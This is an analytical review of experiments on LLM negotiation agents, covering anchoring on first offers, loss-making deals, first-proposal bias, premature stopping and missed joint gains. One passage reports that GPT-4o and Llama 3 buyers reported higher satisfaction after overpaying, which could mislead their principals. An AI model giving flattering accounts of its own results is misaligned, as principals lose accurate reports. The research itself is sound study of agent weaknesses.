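*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated the NegotiationArena experiment with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rank correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, at least as high as for GPT-4. It concludes that better reasoning has not removed anchoring.

The measure may exaggerate the effect of first offers. It converts the seller's first offer and the final price into positions within the bargaining zone, with 0 at the seller's limit and 1 at the buyer's. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45. With limits of 20 and 60, these prices become 0.75 and 0.63. With limits of 40 and 80, they become 0.25 and 0.13. The two positions rise and fall together even though neither price changes.

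The models came close to doing this. Across a wide range of costs, their opening offers clustered on multiples of five, especially 50. In this game, 50 is acceptable to every buyer and is also the middle of the average zone, so a seller that always asked for 50 and met a willing buyer would produce prices that looked fair on average without any bargaining.

Ríos and colleagues also varied the width of the zone from 10 to 90. Sellers gained more in narrow zones, and buyers gained more in wide ones. They split the surplus evenly only at a width of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. One explanation is that sellers base their opening offers on their own cost and on salient round numbers, so a buyer with a higher hidden limit keeps most of the extra surplus.

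The small OpenAI models in Shah and colleagues' house negotiations did not split the difference either. The asking price was $240,000 and the buyers' offers centred on $225,000, so an even split would have been $232,500. The four models' median prices in the main test ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The leading models of spring 2026 also did not all settle near half of the surplus against Zhang and colleagues' simulated counterpart, though two such models might behave differently with each other.

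### The first price in a car sale

In the Salesforce car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed, but only weakly related to the weight that either the buyer or the seller gave to price. The analysis covered 123 sedan deals, pooled from all four information conditions. The researchers conclude that the agents anchored on the first proposal and made local adjustments from there.

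This result avoids the main problem with the GPT-4 correlation. The permitted price range for a sedan did not change between trials, so a high opening could not reflect an unusually high limit. It could still have reflected how much the agent cared about price, but that probably doesn't explain why the final price followed the opening, because the final price barely varied with the weight placed on price.

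The software may have helped keep the first price in place, though. Agents were told to list only the terms they wanted to change, and the program copied the rest from the previous offer, so a price stayed in the contract until an agent changed it. With nine other terms to discuss, some opening prices may have lasted mainly because nobody returned to them. The models also chose their own opening prices, so something else about a negotiation, such as an expensive interior, could have raised both the first price and the final one.

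### Can it be sensible to follow an opening?

The best-known psychology experiment on anchoring used an irrelevant number, so any influence it had on people's answers was a mistake. In the experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

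An asking price is evidence about the seller's limit, the lowest price they will accept, because sellers with higher costs tend to ask for more. Suppose the buyer thinks the limit is equally likely to be $60 or $80. A seller with an $80 limit has a 60% chance of opening at $150, and a seller with a $60 limit has a 30% chance. Otherwise, both open at $120. After seeing $150, the buyer should put the chance of an $80 limit at two-thirds, which makes the expected limit about $73. After seeing $120, the buyer should expect a limit of about $67.

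A buyer with a limit of $100 that aims for the middle of the zone should therefore raise its target by about $3 when the seller asks for $30 more. That is 10 cents per dollar, compared with 50 cents for an agent that splits the openings. The useful measure is how far a buyer moves, and correlation doesn't capture this. A buyer that always raised its price by exactly a tenth of the increase in the opening would still show a perfect correlation.

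Liang and Xu, whose models included GPT-5.2, found results that fit the idea that first offers influence the outcome by conveying information. In their supply contracts, only the buyer knows the level of demand. When buyers opened, they asked for an average of 78 units if demand was high and 42 if it was low. The correlation between the opening and the final contract was 0.91 for quantity and 0.86 for payment. When sellers opened, they proposed about 60 units on average, roughly what they would expect without knowing demand, and the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.38. If models simply stayed close to the first number they saw, the final contracts should have followed the sellers' openings too.

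There are two reasons not to read too much into the contrast. First, high demand makes a large order profitable, so it raises both the buyer's opening and the final quantity, and would do so even if the seller ignored the opening. It also raises the total payment, because the order is larger and the typical price per unit was the same for both kinds of buyer. Second, if most sellers opened close to 60 units, their openings varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The result shows that a correlation of 0.9 can arise without any bias, but these models may still be anchoring on first offers.

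### Experiments that change the opening

A researcher who sets the opening price can at least establish that it affects the outcome. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) had older Gemini models buy a camera from a seller that opened at either $520 or $550. The last column below divides the difference in average price by $30 to show how much the price rose for each extra dollar in the seller's opening. If the two sides had simply split the difference between their openings, it would have risen by 50 cents.

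| Buyer | Average price after $520 | Average price after $550 | Extra paid per extra dollar asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $432.10 | $444.60 | 42 cents |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $455.40 | $470.20 | 49 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $476.00 | $481.40 | 18 cents |

Two of the models came close to the 50-cent rule, and the third followed the opening offer much less. The averages cover only completed deals. Gemini 1.5 Flash closed just 62% of its negotiations in the benchmark's basic market, so the differences may partly reflect which negotiations succeeded. When the buyer opened instead, the two Pro models paid less than in either of these conditions, while Flash paid slightly more.

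Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran a larger test using 161 items from a set of Craigslist listings, with 322 negotiations per condition. Each agent received a target price. In one condition, the researchers also told the seller to start above its target, without naming a figure. In another, they warned the buyer that the seller was doing this.

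Buyers paid more after the high openings with every model. The table gives the increase in the final price as a percentage of the gap between the two sides' targets, converted from the researchers' utility scores. The first four buyers each faced a copy of themselves. The last two, o1 and QwQ, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. o1 faced a GPT-4o seller, and QwQ faced a Qwen2.5 seller.

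| Buyer | Price increase, buyer not warned | Price increase, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| o1 | 28% | 14% |
| QwQ | 18% | 0% |

One of the items was an apartment for which the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. With GPT-4o on both sides, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150. When told to open high, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450, so an opening $200 higher went with a price $300 higher. Splitting the difference can't produce that unless the buyer also bids more. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the seller firmer throughout the negotiation.

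Takenami and colleagues gave the agents a satisfaction questionnaire designed for people. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers reported slightly higher satisfaction after high opening offers, even though they had paid more. The researchers suggest that a large reduction from an inflated price looks like a success. A principal who asked such an agent how the negotiation went could therefore get a misleading answer.

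People are also vulnerable to high openings, but experimenters have found ways to protect them. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found in three experiments that whichever side made the first offer got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on the opener's alternatives, the opener's limit or their own target. Takenami's buyers all had a target in their instructions, but it did not protect them. The closest parallel to this protection among the models is QwQ, which gave up nothing once warned. The other reasoning model, o1, did no better than GPT-4o without the warning but clearly better with it.

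The warning also helps to separate anchoring from sensible inference. An unwarned buyer can't know that an experimenter has inflated the opening price, so it may reasonably take a high price as a sign that the seller's limit is high. The same is true in the camera experiment, where setting the price from outside shows that the opening caused buyers to pay more, but not that they were wrong to respond to it. A warned buyer has much less reason to draw that inference, so the increases that remained for GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are the best evidence here of anchoring. However, the warning didn't say how much the seller had added, so even these buyers had to guess.

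The simulator built by Zhang and colleagues allows a stricter test for anchoring. It draws the counterpart's offers from a known random rule, so a researcher can calculate exactly what an opening offer reveals. Zhang and colleagues already compare agents that must infer the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance with agents that receive the correct probabilities or the facts themselves. To test for anchoring, a researcher would give an agent the facts and vary only the opening offer. A buyer that knows the seller's limit is $60 learns no more about it from an opening of $150 than from one of $120. If the buyer's next bid is still higher after $150, the likely cause is anchoring. The next bid is a better measure than the final price, because a simulated seller that starts higher may also take longer to come down.

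## Do agents accept deals they should refuse?

An agent that follows a high opening offer usually costs its principal part of the surplus, but it can do worse by accepting a price beyond the principal's limit. It can also take the first acceptable proposal without waiting for others, or close a deal when the counterpart would still have improved its offer. Researchers can easily recognise a loss-making deal from its price, but to show that an agent stopped comparing or bargaining too soon, they have to know what else it could have got.

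### Deals worse than no deal

The cleanest test is a negotiation in which no price can suit both sides. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $50, a sale at $55 leaves each of them $5 worse off than walking away, and any other price costs one of them more. Neither agent knows this, so each has to work out that the other won't concede enough, and leave. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, every pairing of the five models faced 200 such listings, for a total of 5,000 negotiations.

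Losing deals were rare. Buyers paid more than their limit in at most 0.4% of these cases. Sellers went below theirs more often, at rates from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 accepted a losing deal in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Each seller met five buyers equally often, so the deals with o3 account for all of GPT-4.1's 2.3% average, and it must have made no losing sales to the other four buyers. The same is true of Flash. Across all sellers, the rates imply about 55 losing sales, 50 of them to o3.

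The instructions probably kept these rates down, because they required each agent to recall its limit and calculate its gain before every decision. A principal writing a casual prompt might not include that requirement.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave their agents less guidance and saw more violations, though some came from older models. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargained over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. At the lowest budget, any price the buyer could afford was below the seller's cost.

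| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

These averages understate the risk to a buyer with little money. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so all the overspending happened at the three tighter budgets. Most sellers also sold below cost more often when the buyer's budget was lowest. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of those cases.

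Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes one example from the experiment. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000, and the agent committed the buyer to $900. That price was 10% below retail but $400 over budget. The agents had instructions to reject any price over budget, though a real buyer who merely hoped to pay $500 might still want the phone at $900.

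Some of the difference between the two experiments' results may come from how they measured agreement. Bergemann and colleagues' agents accepted offers with an explicit command, whereas Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the conversation and judge whether the buyer had agreed, and at what price. GPT-4o could have misread some conversations and so recorded false violations or missed real ones.

In both experiments the agent's instructions stated its limit. In the supply contracts studied by Liang and Xu, the buyer had to calculate it. Suppose the buyer can resell each unit for $60, and demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 40 units and a standard deviation of 10. The seller offers 50 units for $2,500. A careless buyer multiplies 50 by $60 and expects a profit of $500. But the buyer will sell only about 39 units on average, for about $2,350, and so lose about $150.

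The weakest models often signed contracts like this, despite instructions to reject anything that lost money. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, at least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the lowest-tier models, 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). Within the lowest tier, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only two of the nine models that don't reason at length before answering. They were also among the oldest, so the experiment can't show whether their age or the lack of lengthy reasoning led to the higher rates.

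In 109 of the 138 errors, buyers paid more than the goods would bring in, and in the other 29, sellers charged less than their costs. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, sellers made the errors instead. The results probably differ because a seller in a supply contract only has to compare the payment with a known cost, while the buyer has to allow for unsold stock.

Leading models from spring 2026 almost never accepted a losing deal when they knew their limit. Zhang and colleagues tested each of thirteen models in 600 negotiations with no bargaining zone. Twelve models made no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. Some of the simulated counterparts applied heavy pressure, though a scripted counterpart may be less persuasive than o3.

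Even GPT-4o-mini made no such mistakes in that test. But when Zhang and colleagues turned the negotiations into a small trading business, with resale values, delivery costs and overheads, 32.6% of the deals the model closed lost money. Together with the supply contract results, this suggests that a weak model can respect a limit it has been given and still fail to work one out. For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend using ordinary software to do that calculation and block any deal that loses money.

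Training can also make an agent worse at refusing bad deals. Bergemann and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, first on examples of good negotiations and then with reinforcement learning. As a seller facing o3-mini with no bargaining zone, it made losing deals in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after training on the examples and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The reward for the outcome was zero both for walking away and for a losing deal, so it did not favor walking away. The larger Qwen3-14B stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

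### Taking the first proposal

Accepting an offer within the principal's limit can still be a mistake if a better one is coming. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the market's larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, chooses which businesses to message, and asks about prices and features. The businesses' agents answer and send formal proposals. The customer's agent buys by paying for one of them. Its score is

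utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $9 gives the customer 20 − 9 = $11. A restaurant that charges $8 but lacks the required outdoor seating gives 0 − 8 = −$8, so the customer would have been better off buying nothing.

To measure first-proposal bias, the researchers recorded how often agents paid for the proposal that arrived first, second or third. If the proposals were equally good and order didn't matter, agents would choose each about a third of the time. They chose the first 60% to 100% of the time, and the shares for the second and third were often between 0% and 7%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal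 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues describe the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The number is a ratio of selection rates, so if agents choose the first proposal 90% of the time and the third 3%, the advantage is 30-fold. GPT-4.1's selection rates give a ratio of only 4.5. The ratio doesn't measure how much more a fast seller could charge or how much better a late proposal would have to be to win. If all the proposals are identical, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first.

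Accepting the first proposal becomes expensive when proposals differ. Suppose three suitable restaurants each set a price at random between $8 and $12. On average, the first to reply charges $10 and the cheapest charges $9. The score has no penalty for waiting, so an agent that always takes the first proposal gives up, on average, $1 of the $11 its customer could have gained. The loss is much larger if the first restaurant is unsuitable.

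Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that customers lose by accepting early proposals. When the directory returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total utility in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists include more unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals the agents then accept. The extra text may also have confused the agents. When the researchers supplied the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility, so accepting the first proposal does little harm if every candidate is good.

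The stronger agents seem to accept a proposal before comparing it with others, rather than favor whichever is listed first. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. A marketplace might therefore reduce the bias toward early proposals by collecting several and delivering them together.

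That may not remove it entirely. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a shopping agent will pay in response to marketing cues, reports a strong bias towards the first option. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, counts a model's choices as evidence of its preferences only if the model passes a check for order effects.

Sellers' agents can also settle on one buyer too early. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had one seller negotiate with several buyers in separate conversations, with too few messages to bargain fully with everyone. General-purpose models, including reasoning models, tended to pursue the highest early bid without testing whether another buyer could pay more. Suppose one buyer bids $70 and has a limit of $75, while another bids $65 and has a limit of $100. A seller that talks only to the first can't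 get more than $75. Slow replies don't explain this, because every buyer makes an opening bid before the seller's first message.

### Stopping too soon

With only one counterpart, the agent has to judge whether another round would bring a better price. In Liang and Xu's rational benchmark, negotiations always settle within two rounds and average 1.25. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals the level of demand and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that ends the negotiation in round two.

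All nine models settled later than the benchmark on average, so by this standard they usually bargained for too long. Qwen3-Max was the slowest, at 3.75 rounds. Its contracts captured 98.7% of the available surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after it, the lowest of any model.

A slow negotiation can still end in a poor contract. Before discounting, the models lost 4.6% of the possible surplus, and nearly two-thirds of that loss came from poor terms in contracts that were profitable for both sides. Holding out also seems to have increased earnings in some pairings. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, on average it settled after 2.46 rounds and earned $931. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini settled after 2.03 rounds and earned $680. If a seller loses 10% of its profit with each round, the extra delay costs about 4%, far less than the difference in earnings. But GPT-5-mini also faced a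 stronger buyer, so we don't know how much it would have gained by waiting.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a high deal rate reveals little about the quality of the deals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed nearly every feasible deal and GLM-5.1 closed 95.1%, but GLM kept much more of the surplus in each. Over 100 negotiations with our $40 surplus, Doubao would earn about $2,090 and GLM about $2,740. Among the twelve leading models, Doubao ranks first by deals closed but last by surplus captured, while GLM ranks last by deals closed but second by surplus captured.

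The trading-business version measures this in dollars. Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best of the simple concession rules earned $48,776. Both walked away equally often, so the difference came mainly from the terms they accepted. Claude still missed 29% of the possible profit.

Agents miss some of the surplus because they don't know enough about their counterpart, not because they bargain badly. When Zhang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 its counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, the model did at least as well as the best policy they could calculate. Its weaker results in the ordinary test came from not knowing how far the counterpart would go. The same information barely helped GPT-4o-mini, whose shortfall shrank by only 2%.

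Over ten rounds of bargaining, the leading models' stated beliefs about the counterpart stayed about as inaccurate as at the start, or got worse. An agent with such inaccurate beliefs has little basis for deciding whether the next round is worth the risk.

A generous budget may also make agents stop bargaining early. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers won smaller discounts as their budgets rose, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. The researchers conclude that agents with plenty to spend accept any price below the budget. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a buyer whose budget equals the wholesale cost can only make a deal within budget by getting a large discount.

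The overpayments are harder to excuse because the buyers' instructions included the retail price. When their budgets exceeded that price, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than retail. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often began when the seller asked about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions to do so only if necessary, and the seller then raised the price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way.

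### Worthwhile deals that agents miss

Refusing too many deals can destroy more surplus than accepting too many. In Liang and Xu's experiment, only 1.1% of negotiations failed, while 6.5% ended in a contract that lost money for at least one side. Yet the failures destroyed twice as much surplus, because a failed negotiation loses the entire gain from trade. A loss-making contract can still create surplus overall if one side gains more than the other loses, although the losing principal would have been better off with no deal.

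In the trading business, GPT-4o-mini both accepted bad deals and missed good ones. It walked away from 66% of the scenarios, lost money on about a third of the deals it closed, and missed 80% of the possible profit. Telling it to be tougher would probably have prevented some bad deals but lost more good ones. When Zhang and colleagues linked the negotiations into longer sessions with running costs and limited cash, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of them, while the five strongest models survived every session.

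Missed deals are more common when the agent has little room to bargain. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 90% of feasible deals as a buyer when its limit was in the highest fifth, but only 80% when it was in the second-lowest fifth, where bargaining zones tended to be narrower. o3 closed at least 97% at every level.

As a seller, however, o3 performed quite differently in the two experiments that tested it. It closed more feasible deals than any other seller in the tournament, but fewer than average at every budget level in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The products, instructions and opponents all differed, so a model that closes many deals in one setting may not do so in another.

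Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers neither accepted nor left, but kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the negotiation hit the 30-round limit. This happened most with weaker models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. If the budget is below the seller's cost, the stalemate wastes only time and computing, but if a bargaining zone exists, the buyer loses a deal it could have accepted.

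## Who loses when both agents are soft?

When a negotiation fails, both principals lose the gain they could have shared. When two soft agents reach a deal, who loses depends on what they were negotiating. If it was only a price, whatever one principal loses goes to the other. If the contract had several terms, both principals can end up with less than another deal would have given them.

### When price is the only issue

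A sale between our seller, whose limit is $60, and our buyer, whose limit is $100, creates a combined gain of $40 at any price in between. If the buyer's agent accepts $90 when it could have got $72, its principal loses $18 and the seller gains $18, so the total is still $40. In AgenticPay, the benchmark from Liu, Gu and colleagues' *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the price counts against the buyer and for the seller, so it cancels out of their combined score.

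Real contracts have terms besides price, but what a soft negotiator gives up can still go mostly to the other side. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compares small models trained as sellers by reinforcement learning with their untrained versions, on scenarios where both reached a deal. In one training setup, the buyer's loss was 88% of the seller's gain for a 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for a 31-billion-parameter one. The combined score hardly changed, so most of what the untrained sellers gave up had gone to their buyers. In a setup with larger training steps, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, and the combined score rose because the trained sellers reached better contracts overall.

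If both agents are equally soft about price, their concessions may cancel out, and both principals can benefit from closing more deals. Suppose a deal at $80 gains each principal $20. Two firm agents that settle at $80 but close only 80% of feasible deals give each principal an expected $16. Two soft agents that settle at the same price but close 99% give each $19.80. Agreeing sooner can also help both principals. If the surplus shrinks by 10% with each round of delay, the pair shares $40 by agreeing in round one but only about $29 by agreeing in round four. Either principal might still do better by using a firm agent against the other's soft one.

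The negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, offers some support for this. In negotiations with several issues, warm agents created more total value because they closed more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on total value. Agents with more dominant instructions earned more from the deals they closed, but those deals created less total value.

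*Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups* (1999) reports a similar result among students negotiating a joint venture in groups of three. Groups with team incentives failed less often and reached more mutually beneficial agreements than groups with individual incentives. However, team incentives give each person a stake in the total, whereas a principal who sends an agent to buy a car gets only the buyer's share.

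Even when two agents have the same habits, the principal with the stronger position can lose a lot. Liang and Xu had nine models each negotiate with a copy of itself and varied how much each side lost from delay. When delay hurt the buyer much more, rational play would have given the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but the models gave it 40%. When delay hurt the seller much more, the buyer should have received about 91% but got 71%. In both cases the models moved towards an even split, so the side that delay hurt less got a smaller share than it would have under rational play.

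Softness about price can also destroy value if it sends the item to the wrong buyer. Suppose our seller quickly accepts $70 from a buyer whose limit is $75, while another buyer would have paid up to $100. The first sale creates $15 and the second would have created $40, so $25 is lost. The first buyer gains $5, but the seller and the second buyer together get $30 less than they would have from the second sale. A sale also destroys value when no bargaining zone exists, because the item goes to someone who values it less than the seller does.

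### When there are several issues

Suppose principals A and B have to divide two issues. A values the first at 8 points and the second at 2, while B values the first at 2 and the second at 8. Either side can take all or part of an issue.

| Agreement | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Split the first issue, give B the whole second issue | 4 | 9 | 13 |
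| Give each side the issue it values more | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Each principal loses 3 points under the even split, so 6 of the 16 available points go to neither side. An observer who checked only whether the two sides did equally well would think the split fair and miss this loss.

In the middle row, A gives up its half of the second issue and asks for nothing back. A loses 1 point and B gains 4, so the total rises even though A bargained softly. If B then gives up its half of the first issue, both reach 8. Conceding readily therefore doesn't destroy value here. Two soft agents could reach the best agreement in a single exchange if each knew what the other cared about, but they would never reach it by splitting every issue down the middle.

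Research on people suggests that good intentions alone don't lead negotiators to these trades. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined 28 studies and found that negotiators who cared about the other side's results did more problem-solving and achieved higher joint outcomes than selfish ones, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown. One explanation is that someone who yields easily has little reason to keep looking for a better deal. If A is content with 5 points, it can accept the even split, but if it insists on more and also wants B to do well, it has to find the trade.

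### What agents leave unclaimed

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, built negotiations in which they could calculate the loss exactly. They wrote 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supplier contract with five issues and five settings per issue. Every agent had a private table of points. Its ideal contract was worth 100 points, and it was supposed to refuse anything below 30.

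Two of the five issues worked like the ones in our example, with each side caring much more about one of them. On the third issue, the two sides wanted opposite things and cared equally. The fourth mattered little to either side. On the fifth, both sides wanted the same setting and only had to notice that they agreed. Each issue had five settings, which made 3,125 possible contracts, few enough for the researchers to score them all and identify the best.

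Two families of models played each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. They swapped roles, and the instructions either told them to be honest about their priorities or allowed them to mislead. Li and colleagues don't name the models, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to current ones.

The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations, after about six turns on average. The researchers compared these deals with a random baseline, which they calculated for each scenario as the average result of picking at random from all the contracts both sides would accept.

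| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Shared preference missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents did slightly better than chance on joint value. Their agreements were worth about 80% of the maximum, compared with 76% for a random acceptable contract. When each deal is compared with the random baseline for its own scenario, the agents lost 3.7 percentage points less, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. There was no detectable difference on the other two measures.

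Pareto efficiency is a strict test. Only one deal in 154 (0.7%) passed, but a contract can fail because one minor issue is one step away from its best setting. The joint value lost is a better guide to how serious the mistakes were, but it doesn't show how the loss was divided between the two principals. One of them could have received a large share of a smaller total. The missed shared preference is easier to interpret, because changing that setting alone would have made both principals better off.

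The losses in AgenticPay were larger, and its models are known. Liu, Gu and colleagues had each model play both buyers and sellers in 160 tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The agents negotiated price and other terms, such as delivery speed and lease length. At most 8.2% of tasks ran out of time. The average share of the maximum surplus captured by the deals ranged from 57% (InternVL3-38B) to 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its deals, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

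In the AgenticPay tasks that had several buyers or sellers, the maximum is what the best-matched pair could have achieved, so part of the shortfall may come from dealing with the wrong partner. Still, the problem isn't confined to old or unnamed systems, since these were leading models in early 2026.

### Agreeing too soon or misreading the other side?

Two agents can miss a better contract because they stop looking for it or because they don't understand what the other side wants. To test their understanding, Li and colleagues froze the transcripts and had a model read each one from one negotiator's position, with that negotiator's points table, and report what the other negotiator wanted. The model identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its estimates of the lowest score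 the other side would accept were off by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale.

A further test showed that some of the errors came from the reader's own interests. The reader was described as an outsider with interests of its own, and the transcript stayed the same. It identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its interests matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when they were reversed, a difference of 15 points. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone made a difference of only 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior made none.

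This habit of projecting one's own priorities onto others would keep A from seeing the trade in our example. If A assumes that B shares its priorities, A thinks B values the first issue at 8 points and the second at 2. Offering the second issue for the first then looks like asking B to give up 8 points for 2. A expects B to refuse, so splitting both issues seems like the best available deal.

Projection explains the missed shared preference less well, because an agent that assumed its counterpart wanted the same things should have found that issue the easiest. Li and colleagues compare this failure to a different human error, in which people assume that the other side's interests conflict with theirs.

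The evidence that misreading caused the poor deals is also fairly weak. The half of the negotiations in which the model read the other side more accurately lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the other half lost 21.3%. The difference was larger for the shared preference, which 26.7% of deals got right in the more accurate half and 18.8% in the other. But a single model supplied all the readings after the negotiations had ended, and its readings may differ from what the negotiators believed at the time. That would make a real link look weaker than it was.

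In the Salesforce car negotiations, agents who knew the other side's priorities often conceded without getting anything back, which is another reason to doubt that understanding is enough. Cosentino and colleagues found that the two sides' combined score rose only from 1.096 to 1.148 when both had this information. Dishonesty doesn't explain much of the loss either. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6% of the joint value and those told to be honest lost 19.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

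The study also doesn't show that the agents stopped too soon, because the researchers didn't vary how long the agents talked. AgenticPay provides a stronger hint that agents stop too soon. Its agents had up to 20 rounds but finished after 3.2 to 6.6 on average, even though the scoring deducted only 1% per round and a third or more of the surplus remained unclaimed. The two models that stopped soonest, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, also had the lowest overall scores. But they were weaker models in general, so stopping early may not explain their scores.

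The two explanations can also combine. An agent that believes the other side's interests oppose its own will see little point in continuing once it has an acceptable offer. Whether its agreement is premature depends on what it would do with more time. If it would only trade small concessions on the same terms, its principal loses little when it stops. The principal loses mainly because the agent never looks for a different kind of contract.

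### People miss shared interests too

Psychologists had already documented these mistakes in people. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They proposed that such misjudgements were a primary cause of poor compromises. For example, a job candidate and an employer might both prefer the San Francisco office but settle on Chicago because each assumes the other wants New York.

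Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on this problem and called it the lose-lose effect. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, report that people on average failed to get an outcome both sides wanted in about one in five agreements. The agents in Li and colleagues' *Mind or Message?* failed to get one in more than three-quarters of deals. That suggests the agents did much worse, but the tasks differed, and Li and colleagues did not test people on their scenarios. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same issues, number of options and time.

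Thompson and Hrebec note that human negotiators sometimes settled for less even when they knew that their interests were compatible, so misunderstanding was not the only cause. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that when at least one side was a team, the two sides shared more information, judged each other's interests more accurately, discovered more compatible interests and earned a higher joint profit. These results don't show whether sharing information or understanding each other's interests contributed more to the gains.

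### Does longer negotiation raise joint value?

Liang and Xu found mixed evidence that longer negotiations produce better contracts, as we would expect if agents lose value mainly by stopping early. Their strongest models took more rounds and reached more efficient contracts than their weakest, but this pattern did not hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 98.7% of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay, in an average of only 2.45 rounds, while GPT-4o-mini captured 84.6% in 3.40 rounds. When the researchers let GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each move, its negotiations became shorter but no less efficient.

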